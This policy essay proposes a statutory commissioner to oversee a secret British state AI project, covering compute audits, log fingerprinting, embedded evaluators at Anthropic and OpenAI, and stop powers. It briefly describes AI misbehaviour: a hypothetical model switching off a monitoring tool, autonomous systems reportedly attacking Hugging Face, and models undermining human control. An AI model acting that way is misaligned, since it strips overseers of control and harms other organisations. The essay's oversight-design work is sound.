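| Resident staff | Evaluators work on site (banks and AI companies) | Finding a problem months too late |
| Publication | The officer must say whether any information was refused (Canada) | Ministers quietly removing the main finding, as section 37 might allow |
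| Money and computing | Power to stop unlawful spending (New Zealand's Controller) | Work that Parliament never authorised |
| Removal | Only for cause, and only if both houses ask (Canada) | Dismissal for an unwelcome report |

### Choosing and paying the commissioner

The commissioner needs security clearance, which complicates the appointment. If the government's vetting service could reject candidates without giving reasons, ministers would regain the veto that an all-party committee is supposed to take from them. Vetting should therefore happen before the committee chooses, and a rejected candidate should be able to appeal to a judge who can see the evidence. The commissioner's staff would need the same protection.

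The office would also need computing time, which a normal budget does not provide. The Act could guarantee the office 1 per cent of the project's capacity, or 1,000 of the 100,000 chips. Without a guarantee, managers could offer only a few hours at weekends and still say truthfully that they had allowed testing. The commissioner should also be free to pay engineers more than civil service rates.

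### Knowing that the project exists

British governments have hidden a large technology project before. In the 1970s they upgraded the Polaris nuclear missile under the code name Chevaline without telling Parliament the cost. The estimated cost rose from £175 million in 1972 to about £1 billion, partly because of inflation, before the defence secretary, Francis Pym, disclosed the project in January 1980. The informal reporting rule followed in 1982, but ministers still kept the Afghan scheme from the auditor four decades later.

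A legal duty would have to be more precise. The ministry's accounting officer might have 14 days to notify the commissioner once a project had committed £100 million to advanced AI or planned a training run of more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act would count linked contracts together, so that officials could not split a project to stay below the threshold. It would make deliberate concealment a crime. It would allow no exception for national security, because the commissioner would be cleared to receive secret information.

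A minister could still order officials to keep quiet. The Act should therefore put the same duty on the Treasury, the chip supplier and the data centre operator. Hiding the project would then require people in several organisations to break the law, and any one of them could reveal the project.

### Models, logs and computing records

The Act should give the commissioner's staff user accounts for every version of the model, including unreleased ones. It should also let them read the model's written reasoning and the logs showing who gave it instructions and what it did.

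Computing records would help them look for undeclared work. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the project's records account for only 66 million, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the missing 6 million hours amount to about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is roughly what Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Someone should have to explain the gap, though it might only reflect broken machines or bad record-keeping.

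This check would miss smaller changes. Retraining an existing model to obey one minister might take a tiny fraction of the month's computing, so the staff would also have to test how the model behaved. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially agents working for governments. The commissioner could test whether the model refuses by giving it an unlawful instruction that appears to come from the prime minister's office.

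Deleted logs are a simpler problem. Each day the project's computers could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the logs and send it to the commissioner. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but it could not show whether the system had recorded everything.

### Lessons from evaluators inside AI companies

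The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. A secret state project would also be limited in what it could publish.

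Anthropic started with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
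| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and records, with limits on contact with staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | No Transluce results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's terms, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), are clearly better on access. The company compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk with the public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.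 METR could at least disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes researchers as saying that the result fell well short. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. If approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer with a serious worry about a state project should be able to speak to the commissioner's staff without managers finding out.

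Some of OpenAI's terms are worth copying. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the research lab will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected the lab's conclusions. The unredacted report will go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

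All these rights depend on agreements with the companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic did not use the veto. The newer terms are better, but a company can still withdraw them. For this reason, Gyges (2026) argues in a sharply critical blog post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not a meaningful check. If Parliament put such rights in a statute, ministers would need a new Act to withdraw them.

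Gyges also objects that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. Resident staff in a state project would face the same temptation to go easy on colleagues they saw every day. The commissioner could move resident staff to other work after two years and bar them from taking a job with the project for two years after that.

### Auditing afterwards and supervising live

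An auditor examines decisions after officials have made them, while a supervisor follows the work as it happens and can intervene. Auditing afterwards is usually enough when a ministry buys trucks, but it may come too late for a frontier model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A state project might never release its model publicly, so there might be no obvious moment for a final test.

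Suppose that on 9 March, eight days into a training run, the commissioner's staff notice that the model has switched off a monitoring tool during a test. An ordinary value-for-money report might mention this the following winter, but resident staff could tell the project's director that day and require a written answer within 48 hours. If the answer was poor, the commissioner could warn the minister and a committee of security-cleared MPs while the run was still under way.

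An officer of parliament could do all of this, since observing and reporting are already part of an auditor's job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes similar work inside OpenAI, including checks on whether training encourages a model to undermine human control and whether the model tries to do so during internal use.

An AI commissioner who had approved a training run could hardly give Parliament an independent judgement of it later, and the minister could answer any criticism by pointing to that approval. If Parliament wanted outside approval for the most dangerous steps, judges would be a better choice. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, judicial commissioners must approve many surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. If judges approved those steps, the AI commissioner could examine how well both the minister and the judge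 had done their jobs.

### Stopping money or computing

The commissioner could still have a power, like that of New Zealand's Controller, to stop spending that Parliament had not authorised. Limits on spending would be too weak on their own, because the ministry could keep training models fairly cheaply once it owned the chips. The project should therefore need Parliament's authorisation for its computing as well.

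For example, Parliament might allow the project £1.5 billion and 10²⁷ calculations in a year. If the project had used nine-tenths of the computing by January and planned a run that needed another fifth of the yearly total, the run would take it a tenth over the limit. The commissioner could then order the data centre not to start the run until the House of Commons approved more computing, without having to judge whether the run was dangerous. The same power could apply if officials had turned off the logs or skipped a safety test that the law required.

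For a less clear danger, the Act could allow a temporary order like the one already suggested for private companies, limited to 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Systems already defending the country's computer networks should be exempt, because stopping them could cause the harm the office was meant to prevent. The power would have little effect on a finished model that someone had copied to computers elsewhere.

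The United States could not copy this arrangement in full. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let the Comptroller General, an official it could remove, decide on federal budget cuts, because this amounted to executing the law. An AI commissioner whom Congress could remove might inspect a project and report on it, but could not order it to stop. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three major frontier AI bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That might work for private companies, but a regulator inside the executive would be badly placed to block a project the president wanted.

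### Secret reports and the people cleared to read them

Britain and Canada already let outsiders examine secret work, though ministers keep considerable control. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House votes on the nominees from its own membership. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information from the committee, and it sends its reports to the prime minister before publishing them.

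In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference. He did not clear it for publication before the December election, and it did not come out until July 2020. The delay was enough to keep the report from voters when they might have wanted it.

The committee has also had trouble with resources. Its staff worked in the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, objected to the Cabinet Office's control over the staff and warned that the committee might be unable to continue without more money. A commissioner whose budget came through MPs and who employed their own staff would avoid this problem.

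Canada divides the work between two bodies. One is the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created in 2017. The cabinet appoints its members, who are MPs and senators, on the prime minister's recommendation. Members give up their immunity from prosecution for revealing secrets in Parliament. The prime minister can order them to remove sensitive material from their reports.

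The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which began work in 2019, has expert members and full-time staff instead. The law entitles it to any information a federal department holds except cabinet secrets, explicitly including documents covered by solicitor-client privilege. Its reviewers have had their own office and computer access inside the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. Without such access, reviewers can end up relying on the people under review to find the records, even with a strong legal right to see them. In its early annual reports, the agency complained that it lacked similar access at the Communications Security Establishment.

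The commissioner's staff should be modelled on the expert agency, and the group that reads their reports on the committee. A small group of security-cleared MPs could receive every report in full and question ministers in private. The Australian committee could not do this properly after the Attorney-General censored the Hawkei audit. No party should hold a majority of the seats. Ministers could ask for cuts to the public version only on security grounds, and a judge would settle disputes.

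Even a heavily redacted report should include answers to a few questions set in the Act: whether the commissioner got all the access requested, whether the project stayed within its legal limits, and whether any redaction removed evidence for an important conclusion. Ministers would struggle to argue that a yes-or-no answer to any of these was a military secret. If the project's existence was still classified, the commissioner could give one set of answers covering all state AI work.

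### When the government controls the legislature

A government able to run such a project would normally have a majority in the House of Commons, and nearly every protection described here depends on that House. The government's MPs could approve a budget line too vague to set a useful limit. They could ignore a report that the ministry had refused access, leaving the commissioner with no other remedy, as Kenneth Dye was after the Petrofina case. If the commissioner became a serious obstacle, they could rewrite the Act.

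An office that looks independent might help a government avoid scrutiny. Cullen describes research by Warwick Funnell, who distinguished real independence from conditional independence, in which the law protects an auditor but the executive still controls the auditor's funding. Conditional independence lets governments advertise their openness while keeping some indirect control. A prime minister could defend a reckless AI project by saying that a commissioner had found nothing wrong, even if the commissioner had too few engineers to find the problems.

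Some constitutional scholars respond that such watchdogs should not belong to the legislature. Tushnet (2021), in *The New Fourth Branch*, argues that democracies need separate institutions for jobs that politicians cannot be trusted to do because of a conflict of interest. Khaitan (2021) calls them "guarantor institutions" in an article of that name. Their task is to give a credible and lasting guarantee of a constitutional rule that politicians have reasons to break, such as the rule that elections must be fair.

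Canada's officers of parliament already fit this theory fairly well. Chaplin's law thesis *Officers of Parliament* (2009) found that they did not clearly belong to the legislature, the executive or the courts. Because they are not elected and do not answer through a minister, their authority needs another justification, which Chaplin found in the basic principles they protect, such as integrity in government. An AI commissioner could claim similar authority to make sure that nobody used a state AI system to escape elections or the law.

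In South Africa, such a body prevailed over a parliamentary majority. The Public Protector, an ombudsman protected by the constitution, found in 2014 that President Jacob Zuma had benefited improperly from public spending on his private home and should repay part of the money. The National Assembly, where Zuma's party had a majority, adopted a report that cleared him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Public Protector's remedy was binding unless a court set it aside, and that the Assembly had failed in its duty to hold Zuma to account. Zuma then repaid the amount he owed.

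British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and entrenchment would bind a British government only if that government chose to respect it. The commissioner would therefore have to rely on political protection, which works better in some parliaments than others.

**All-party committees** help most when the government's own members are willing to defy it. In 2020 Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling to chair the Intelligence and Security Committee, on which Conservatives held five of the nine seats. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the post with his own vote and the opposition's four. The government expelled him from the parliamentary party, but he kept the chair, and the committee published the Russia report within a week. One independent-minded MP was enough in that case, but a government can choose its nominees more carefully in future.

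**Second chambers.** The House of Lords can delay most bills by a year, which is a long time in AI development, but it can delay a bill that deals only with public money by just a month. Australia's Senate can block a bill outright.

**Minority parliaments.** In December 2009 Stephen Harper's government had no majority in Canada's House of Commons, and the House ordered it to produce secret papers about prisoners in Afghanistan. The government refused. In April 2010 the Speaker, Peter Milliken, ruled that the House was entitled to the papers, and most of the parties agreed that a few MPs would read them in private. After Harper's Conservatives won a majority in 2011, the government released about 4,000 pages and ended the process. The House had the same right to documents throughout, but MPs enforced it only while the government could lose a vote.

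**Publicity** is the weakest protection when a project is classified, because few voters will defend a commissioner whose work they cannot read about. Public answers to a fixed set of questions about access and legal limits would give the opposition and journalists something to pursue, but would not show whether the model itself was dangerous.

The Act could also make it inconvenient to get rid of the commissioner. The legal authority to spend money or use computers on advanced AI could lapse if the commissioner's and deputy's posts were both empty for 30 days, much as a long vacancy in the Comptroller's post would hold up the government's payments. A government that wanted to abolish the office would then have to ask MPs to vote explicitly to let it build advanced AI without independent oversight, though it might win that vote.
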